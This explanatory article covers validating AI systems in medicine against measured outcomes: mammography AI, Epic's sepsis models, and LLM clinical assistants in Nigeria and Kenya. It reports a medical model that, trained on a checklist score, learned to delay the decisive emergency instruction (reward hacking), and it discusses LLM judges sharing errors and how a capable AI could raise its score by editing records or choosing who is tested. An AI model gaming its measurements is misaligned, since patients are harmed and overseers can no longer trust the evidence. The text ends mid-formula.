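# Checking AI judgements against measured real-world outcomes, and how long the feedback takes

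## What it means to check a model against measured outcomes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, drive cars and screen payments for fraud, and anyone who relies on them needs to know how often they go wrong. One way to find out is to have another judge, human or machine, review the system's work. The other is to measure what happened afterwards, such as whether the patient fell ill, the car crashed or the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

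Some clinics in the United States and Hungary, and the screening programme in Denmark's capital region, already use AI to read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. If an AI reads a woman's mammogram as clear, that judgement can be checked against another reading or against what later happens to her. A second AI could read the same images within seconds, and a radiologist within days. When Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI alongside normal work at 12 London sites, the median time from the screen to the finished AI reading was 17.7 minutes, and to the first human reading 2.08 days. Waiting for the outcome takes longer, but a tumour that the AI missed will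 often come to light within two years or so, as a lump or on a later scan.

The AI's "clear" is a model judgement, meaning any prediction, classification, recommendation or action by an AI system that can turn out right or wrong. Whether cancer appears is an external outcome, meaning a measurement of the world made by neither the model under test nor another judge of its output. The radiologist's look at the images is expert review, in which people rate a model's output or the record of a case without observing what happened afterwards. The second AI is an automated audit, meaning software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or records without waiting for the outcome. Feedback latency is the time from the model's judgement to when someone can act on outcome evidence about it. For the mammogram it is at least two years, and longer in Britain, where women return for screening every three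 years.

### What waiting adds

The result can depend heavily on which outcomes the AI is checked against. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI over old mammograms from 115,973 women at five services of the NHS, Britain's public health system. It caught 91% of the cancers that the screening programme had found at that same visit, but 54% of all cancers found within 39 months.

The percentages imply that the AI flagged about 800 of the 876 cancers the programme had found at the original visit. Another 336 women were diagnosed between screens (interval cancers), and 789 at their next screen. The AI flagged only a quarter of these later cases, or about 280 women. The narrower count classes all 1,125 women with later cancers as healthy, so the AI's misses among them are not counted as misses, and its 280 or so early catches are counted as false alarms.

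This also happens with systems other than Google's. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* is a Norwegian study of one such system. In that study, the tenth of examinations with the highest AI scores included 93% of the cancers found at screening but only 38% of the interval cancers.

By the 39-month measure, the AI still caught more cancers than the first human reader, who caught 44%. Some later cancers could not have been caught at screening, because the tumour was invisible or not yet there. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at 19 interval cancers that an AI had rated low risk. They classed 12 as true negatives because the earlier images showed no sign of cancer.

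Expert review can also reject judgements that later prove right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had pairs of experienced readers settle cases in which an AI had replaced one of the two usual human readers. The pairs overruled the AI's decision to recall 93 women who did have cancer, 80 of whom were diagnosed only later. An evaluation that treated the readers' verdict as the truth would have counted all 93 recalls as AI errors. But the readers' review also removed many false alarms, raising the share of healthy women who were not recalled from 88% to 97%. And in 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded tumour position, the AI had marked the wrong place, so those correct recalls may have been partly luck.

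### Judges that check judges

Expert review is also limited because the experts may not be better than the model. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* compares a developer in this position to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. The usual substitute for expert review is an LLM judge, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that grades another system's output.

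An LLM judge is cheap and fast, but it can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A and a model answers B. The judge has no answer key, so if it would also choose B, it marks the model correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models often share wrong answers. On one public leaderboard, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where a GPT-family judge grading clinical text written by a GPT model may give high marks to errors that neither system can recognise. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models'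 mistakes also seem to become more similar as the models improve. This is a problem for oversight because people have the most trouble finding strong models' mistakes themselves.

The obvious remedy is a second judge to check the first. But then somebody has to check the second judge, and if it shares the same blind spots the problem has only moved. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, put a number on how little the extra judges add. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

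*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli's nine language models, from seven model families, had an average correlation of 0.391 on a test of how sentences relate to each other. Nine judges therefore came to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of further judges would bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 91% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have been right practically always. A change in the type of judge may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested a classifier-like judge of a quite different design, and LLM judges repeated 96% of its most confident errors, against 50% if the errors had been independent.

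*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) concludes that using a model's judgement to justify judgements of the same kind is circular, and that improving the judge cannot fix this. That seems too strong, because two votes are better than one and a judge with a known error rate is useful. But measuring the error rate requires a reference to compare the judge against. Kim and colleagues had an answer key, and Kohli had the majority view of 100 human annotators on every item. Without such a reference, a researcher can't tell whether nine judges who agree are right or are all making the same mistake.

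Where no answer key exists, a measured outcome can supply the reference. It does not need checking against a further judgement, because whether a tumour grows does not depend on what anyone thought of the mammogram. But outcomes take time to arrive. Two weeks into the London deployment, Kelly and colleagues had no follow-up outcomes, so they used the share of women the AI would have recalled to decide whether its threshold was right. Teams in other industries make similar compromises. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with people who run such systems in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Six groups monitored their models' predictions. Four tracked outcomes, and slow feedback was among the obstacles they described.

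### The basic measures

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the model flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that it clears. The rates that Kelly and colleagues published for the AI alone, over 39 months, work out to roughly these counts:

| | Cancer within 39 months | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 1,080 | 6,500 |
| AI cleared | 920 | 107,500 |
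| All women | 2,000 | 114,000 |

Sensitivity is 1,080 / 2,000, or 54%, and specificity is 107,500 / 114,000, or 94%. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 57 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false positives. About six in every seven women whom the AI flagged had no cancer.

Sensitivity also depends on which outcomes the researchers count. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, compared screening by radiologists working with an AI against the standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% for the AI-supported group. This figure can't be compared directly with the British 54%, because it describes radiologists and AI together and leaves out cancers that only the next round of screening found.

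Calibration applies to models that attach a probability to each case. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a 20% risk, about 20% go on to have the event, such as 100 patients out of 500. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, compared the cancer rates expected for a commercial mammography product with those measured at an American hospital. The vendor expected 167 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the highest risk category. The hospital found 136 per 1,000 among women with no earlier breast surgery or biopsy marker, which is fairly close, but only 49 per 1,000 among women who had had surgery. The cancer rate still rose from each risk category to the next in both groups, so the model put the categories in the right order even though the expected rate was far too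 high for women who had had surgery.

Some systems, such as self-driving cars, make a continuous stream of small decisions, and nobody can mark each one right or wrong. Evaluators instead use an event rate, which is the number of events divided by the amount of exposure. Six crashes in four million miles, for example, is 1.5 per million miles. For screening, the exposure can be the number of women screened. In MASAI, the AI-supported group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872 women, so those rates correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers.

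Eleven cancers is a small difference, and chance alone could produce it. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value about 95% of the time if the study were repeated many times. For a count of rare events, a rough version is the count plus or minus twice its square root. Here that gives 82 ± 18, or 1.2 to 1.9 per 1,000 women, close to the published interval of 1.23 to 1.92.

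The ratio of the two groups' rates was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since that range includes 1, the trial does not establish that AI support prevents interval cancers. It does rule out a rise of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The width of such an interval depends far more on the 82 cancers than on the 53,000 women. Halving the width relative to the rate would take about four times as many cancers, which would require far more women or many more years.

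A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. Between the 2016 mammograms that Kelly and colleagues used to set their system's threshold and the 2023 deployment, the X-ray machines, the human readers' habits and the mix of patients all changed. A randomised trial such as MASAI assigns people by chance to the AI or the standard process over the same period, so other changes affect both groups alike and any difference larger than chance would produce is due to the AI.

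How far a measured outcome can guide the people who oversee an AI system depends on whether the measurement is independent of the model and of those who judge its output, whether it measures what they want to know, and whether it arrives in time. An interval cancer rate, for example, is evidence about missed tumours, but it cannot show whether earlier detection saved anyone's life. To be in time, the result must arrive while the clinic still uses the same software on the same machines.

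## How independent the measurement is of the model

A measurement is independent of an AI model if the same facts would produce the same result whatever the model answered. A rapid malaria test comes close, because the strip reacts to the parasite and not to anybody's diagnosis, but reading the strip is only one of the steps in producing a statistic.

A clinic's count of the malaria cases its AI missed depends on five steps. A patient has malaria (the event), and a test detects it (the sensor). Someone chooses to test the patient and write down the result (the decision to record), someone decides whether a faint line counts as malaria (the classification), and someone chooses which patients go into the total (the analysis). The AI can't alter the test strip, but it can advise the health worker not to use one. If the patient is infected, the case then never enters the statistics, and the AI's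 miss rate looks lower than it is. Checking for independence therefore means asking, at every step, who or what produced the result and whether the model or the company behind it could have changed it.

### From self-assessment to laboratory tests

The rows of this table run from the least independent source of a verdict to the most.

| Source of the verdict | How the model can affect it |
|---|---|
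| The model assesses its own answer | Completely |
| An LLM judge grades the answer | The judge may make the same errors as the model |
| Experts read a record that the model helped write | The model shapes what the experts see |
| Experts read an image or record that the model read but did not write | Not at all, but both miss whatever the source does not show |
| Someone examines the patient or watches the event without seeing the model's answer | The model may influence who gets examined |
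| A laboratory test or instrument reading follows a fixed procedure | The model may influence who gets tested |

An expert who reads the same image as the model can miss the same things. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, on dental scans. In 33 of them, the researchers scored the AI against people's readings of the same images. Only six used an independent reference suited to detecting the disease, such as a CT scan to check an ordinary X-ray.

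This matters because the X-ray shows so little of the disease. In human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions that tissue sections confirmed. Suppose an AI flags 90% of the cases that such a reader flagged and 2% of those the reader cleared, and that it knows nothing about the disease beyond what the reader's labels taught it. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate its sensitivity to the disease itself as

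0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73 ≈ 0.26

where 0.27 is the share of lesions the reader saw and 0.73 the share the reader missed. A reported 90% would then mean 26%. An AI that had learned to see more than its teachers would do better than this.

One family of commercial products had a sensitivity of 92.3% when the reference was people's readings of the same X-rays. In another study, where the reference was CT scans that specialists had read blind, its sensitivity was 47.9% and clinicians' was 65.3%. The two studies also differed in size and in their patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole difference between 92.3% and 47.9%.

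A reference can be independent of the model and still be inaccurate. The CT scans in the cadaver study did much better than the X-rays but still found only 89% of the lesions. A reference can also measure the wrong thing. A dark patch at the root of a tooth may be a cyst or a tumour, and in two series of such lesions, 5.6% and 42.4% had a cause other than tooth infection, depending on how the researchers had selected the patients.

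### The Nigerian clinic study

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these checks to the same patients. It covered 660 visits to two private outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. A community health worker, with a three-year diploma and no medical degree, questioned each patient and drafted a care plan. An LLM commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. Neither version affected the patient's care. An on-site physician independently examined and treated the patient, then graded both of the health worker's plans, usually by the next day, without knowing which was which. A software error disrupted the random ordering of the plans in the first weeks, leaving 491 visits with correctly randomised blinded review. The published ratings cover 450 of them.

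In response to the LLM, the health workers changed the tests they would order in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits they said the LLM had helped them provide better care, and in 0.5% they reported that it had made an error.

Academic physicians who had never met the patients also graded the notes for 59 of them, with two physicians grading each patient's notes. These 59 were atypical because the researchers picked patients whose unassisted plan the on-site physician had rated as very harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings.

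| Who judged the plans | Patients | Unassisted plans with an error | Change with LLM help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the notes | 59 | 63% | −15.8 points |
| On-site physicians, same patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 points |
| On-site physicians, all rated visits | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points |

Only the academics' figure is larger than chance would easily explain. Across all 450 visits, the on-site physicians saw small gains. Missing medications fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and missing care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests they considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

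The gap between the two groups of doctors could be much smaller than the 12 points in the table, because with 59 patients each group's figure has a margin of about nine points either way. Prejudice against AI does not seem to explain the disagreement. When the on-site physicians guessed which plan was assisted, they were right 58% of the time. They tended to prefer the plan they thought was assisted, and adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

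The laboratory tests checked the plans independently of either group's opinion of them. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The counts below compare the results with the tests each plan called for.

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a positive result | 15 | 15 | 49 |
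| Of these, test ordered by health worker, before → after LLM | 13 → 12 | 2 → 3 | 4 → 5 |
| Of these, test ordered by on-site physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Negative patients for whom health worker ordered the test, before → after LLM | 300 → 278 | 25 → 38 | 37 → 60 |

The LLM's comments led to fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for the other two conditions. The number of sick patients found hardly changed, going from 19 of the 79 positive results to 20. The one malaria case that was lost came from a misunderstanding. The LLM had told the health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug. Without the LLM, treatment plans for these conditions were wrong in 7.4% of cases. With it, the rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

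The on-site physicians examined the patients and had more training, but they ordered the right test for only 16 of the 79 positives, so a plan that differed from theirs could still have been better. About a third of the malaria laboratory results and nearly two-thirds of those for urinary infection did not come from a test, because the researchers counted patients who reported no relevant symptoms as negative. This does not make the results dependent on the model, because a fixed checklist, not the LLM, determined who was offered a test. The pattern was similar among the patients who were tested.

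Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement between the academics and the on-site physicians to patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, though well-written notes may also have misled the academics. The LLM prompted health workers to treat the high blood pressure, even though its instructions listed it as a low priority, and the academics gave more credit for this than the on-site physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, but the on-site physicians may have known that the patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the pills. Nobody measured whether these patients went on to have strokes and heart attacks, which would settle the question.

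### What a record leaves out

Reviewers who have only the notes can check a plan against them, but not whether they describe the patient accurately. If a health worker never asks about pain on urinating, the notes won't mention it, and a plan without a urine test will look reasonable. An LLM that works from the same notes has the same problem. When Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health workers' account of symptoms and signs with the physicians', the number of the LLM's suggestions on tests and drugs that matched the physician's plan rose from 0.86 to 0.98 per patient. So missing information explains some of the LLM's poor advice, but apparently not most of it.

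Medical records were unreliable long before AI wrote any of them. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers with audio recorders followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 visits. They could confirm 53.2% of the physical examinations that the notes described in checkable terms. They could confirm 38.5% of the documented questions about symptoms, or 54.2% after excluding the stock phrase that all other symptoms were negative. The doctors mostly did the examinations relevant to the main complaint. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, there were only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region that observers could not confirm. A reviewer of these notes would therefore be misled more often about side issues than about the main complaint.

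Omissions are harder to spot than inventions because they leave nothing on the page. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, reviewers compared 49 filmed visits with the clinicians' notes. The notes left out most of the issues that patients had raised, yet they scored above 4 out of 5 on every quality item assessed except thoroughness. *Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) also describes how, as case records pass into publications and databases, it becomes hard to tell whether a doctor ruled out a symptom or nobody looked for it.

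AI now writes part of the record too, and software that checks its notes has the same difficulty with omissions. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports that across eight designs, LLM judges were good at detecting added or altered facts but did little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Detection of omissions partly recovered when the judge checked each fact in the visit transcript against the note. This works because the transcript is a separate source, but it still cannot reveal a question the doctor never asked.

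An error that AI puts into the record can also spread. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) had one language model insert an unsupported possible diagnosis into old hospital records and another summarise them. The main summarising model repeated 16% to 25% of the inserted diagnoses, depending on the type of diagnosis, and the usual quality scores did not detectably change. A clinician reviewed 24 of the insertions and considered only 14 to be real errors of this kind. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

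### When the model helps write the answer key

Incorporation bias arises when the model's output helps determine the "truth" against which researchers score it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have an infection. An AI flags 60 of the infected patients and 90 of the 900 others, so its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 90%. The hospital has no independent test and treats the doctor's final diagnosis as the truth. Its doctors would get every case right on their own, but they see the AI's answer first, and when it is wrong they go along with it half the time. The hospital's records then look like this:

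| | Doctor records infection | Doctor records no infection |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 105 | 45 |
| AI cleared | 20 | 830 |

Judged by these records, the AI has a sensitivity of 84% (105/125) and a specificity of 95% (830/875). The AI has not improved, and 65 patients have the wrong diagnosis because of it. If the doctors had always deferred to the AI, it would have scored 100% on both.

Laboratory tests can have the same problem. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a newer blood test for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the definition of infection included the older test that the newer one was compared with, so the older test was judged partly against its own results.

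Hiding the AI's answer from the doctors removes incorporation bias. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that this would not help with the dental X-rays, because the reader and the AI miss the same lesions even though neither sees the other's answers.

A model can also score too well when it is tested against labels from the same source as its training data, because it may have learned that source's mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from the same public collection. By the collection's labels, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees found 23 of the images too ambiguous to call. By the panel's labels for the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%,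 which could be chance. This at most suggests that the shared labels inflated the first gain, because dropping almost half the images makes any effect harder to establish, and the panel's members often disagreed about the exact grade.

### Two borderline cases

A diagnosis by a doctor who saw the AI's answer can still be a useful check, depending on what the doctor did next. If the AI's warning led to a biopsy, the tissue result is independent of the AI, although the decision to take the biopsy was not. If the doctor only looked at the same scan again, the AI's answer may have determined the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that a positive first test can make readers search the second one more carefully for disease. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of even experienced radiologists. A simple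 precaution is to have the doctor record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, as the students in the knee study did.

It is harder to say how independent the record of a self-driving car's crash is, because the company that operates the car often also owns the sensors that recorded it. The crash itself is a physical event, but if the company uses software to search the sensor data for collisions, the software might miss an object that the car also failed to detect on the road. Manufacturers and operators also file their own crash reports under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, issued by NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. NHTSA has found that some of them misclassified the type of automation in the car. Companies may also ask to keep the description of the crash and the software version confidential, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO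 Extension* (2026).

The operator's report is largely independent of the driving software but not of the company, which has an interest in a low count. Evidence of a serious crash is more independent, because the crash may leave a police report, a hospital record and an insurance claim that the company did not write. For a light scrape at low speed, the company's data may be the only record.

### A system's influence on its own measurements

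A model can affect its measurements without anyone intending it. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a deployed model that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. Its risk scores sometimes fell because the latest laboratory results were old, and a clinician could mistake the drop for recovery. The model may also have influenced the clinicians' behaviour that its predictions depend on, but the data do not establish cause.

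Developers can create the same problem by training a model on a score. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical model trained to earn points for each item on a checklist. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as telling the patient to call emergency services, and recover the lost points with extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training, when judged on physicians' criteria that the developers had kept out of training.

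A more capable system would have more ways to influence how its performance is measured. If it can edit the record, choose who gets tested or decide which events to report, it may be able to raise its score without any change in patients' health or road safety. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training that rewards the score will favour whatever raises it. The obvious protection is to have someone else choose the cases and hold the results, which is fairly easy if the system only writes notes but much harder if it runs the whole clinic.

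## Patient outcomes as a check on medical AI

Suppose a hospital installs software that warns of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital can judge the software by whether it gives high scores to the patients who go on to develop sepsis, whether doctors who see the scores treat the right patients sooner, and whether fewer patients die. Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the next. An accurate warning changes nothing if the doctor had already noticed the problem, and better treatment may make no difference to a patient who would have recovered anyway.

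Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, point out that a model already in use may remain just as accurate but stop helping patients, because staff have changed their routines and no longer act on its alerts.

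### Does the model predict the outcome?

Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

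Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63.

The model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis, according to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions. That is about 6,900 stays with an alert, about 830 of them with sepsis. About 1,700 other patients had sepsis but no alert, which gives a sensitivity of 33%. A doctor who followed up every alert would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis.

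Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan researchers used diagnostic criteria from two American health agencies, while Epic's definition relied on sepsis-related treatment and care, according to NHLBI, the American heart, lung and blood institute. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes an imprecise way to decide who had sepsis and when it began. A billing code also depends on somebody recognising the sepsis, so a model that predicts billing codes well may be predicting which cases doctors will notice.

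The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics, so the score could rise after a doctor had suspected an infection and prescribed them. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a follow-up on 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate on predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. A respectable AUC can therefore come from correct predictions that arrive too late to help, when doctors already suspect sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 at other hospitals.

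Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Each hospital trains this version on its own past patients, and it predicts sepsis according to a clinical definition (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems.

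| Range across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, and its warnings depended less on the doctors' suspicions. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among the sepsis patients it flagged, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site. Most flagged patients still did not have sepsis. The results also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available.

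The comparison may slightly favour the new version. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and clinicians saw the new version's alerts during the study but not the old version's. An alert that prompted those orders could therefore help a patient meet the definition of sepsis, making the prediction count as correct. This was probably uncommon, because the definition also required signs of organ failure, and sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier level.

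By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 were still using version 1. When a later review criticised sepsis models, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies reviewed concerned first-generation models, and pointed to the four-system validation. That reply is fair as far as predicting sepsis goes. But Wong and colleagues did not compare patients treated with the alerts against similar patients treated without them, so their study can't show whether the alerts improved treatment or saved lives.

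### Do clinicians decide better?

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often has no senior doctor to consult. In early 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. The tool then shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something looks wrong.

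*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics, where Penda had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff were co-authors. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Estimated from the published figures, diagnostic error rates were about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment error rates were about 57% and 49%.

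These are large effects for software that costs a few cents per visit, but the reviewers saw only the records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end of the study. Errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%, but reviewers could rate a fuller note as better care even if the officer had asked the same questions. Better writing is less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate prescriptions, which the reviewers also found. In the Nigerian study, too, doctors who read the notes saw more improvement than doctors who had examined the patients.

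The reviewers often disagreed. On a scale called kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. Random disagreement of this kind tends to hide a real difference rather than create a false one. A shared preference for complete notes is a bigger concern, because it would bias all the ratings in the same direction.

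Korom and colleagues also had two LLMs review the records. The LLM reviews showed treatment errors falling by 19% and 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' reviews. The researchers suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians who had spent weeks meeting one LLM's criteria may have learned to write notes that other LLMs rate highly.

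Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain that difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Surprisingly, patients were less likely to have sought care elsewhere if the reviewers thought they had received an inappropriate drug (7.9%) than if they had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Patients given an unnecessary antibiotic may be more satisfied than those given good advice, so counting dissatisfied patients can make the worse decision look better.

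### Do patients fare better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial of the same tool with patients' health as its main outcome. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the patients, because an officer who had seen the AI's advice for one patient would remember it when treating the next. In this design, called a cluster-randomised trial, each officer's patients form a cluster. Fifty-two officers had AI Consult and 51 did not.

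The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants phoned on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group a patient was in. Two physicians from a panel of six, who also did not know the group, then judged independently whether each reported event counted as treatment failure. The outcome therefore combines facts, such as whether a patient went to hospital, with judgements that are partly opinion, such as whether a diagnosis was missed.

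| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients who died or went to hospital | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. Records from the AI group had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note.

In the counts above, the odds of failure (patients with a failure divided by patients without one) were slightly higher with AI, at 1.08 times the odds without it. The trial's main result, which adjusts for clinic and clinical officer, suggests lower odds with AI. The adjusted ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

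For example, suppose Clinic A has sicker patients than Clinic B, and by chance more of the officers at Clinic A have the AI.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis gives more weight to comparisons within a clinic, so it shows better results for the AI group.

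The Kenyan groups were similarly uneven. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients had more failures for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw totals would make the AI look worse than it was. The analysis also let each officer have a different underlying failure rate, so that a few officers with many failures would not dominate the result.

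The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI, but this is weaker support than it sounds because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. With so few failures per clinic, many of the 14 estimates will reflect that average rather than the clinic's own data.

### Why a modest benefit could go unnoticed

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only gives advice. If the tool had instead prevented one failure in five, about 75 patients in the AI group would have had a failure, compared with 94 in the other group. Chance alone can produce that gap of about 19, because the difference between two counts of about 94 can easily vary by twice the square root of their sum, or about 27.

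The number of patients needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, is roughly

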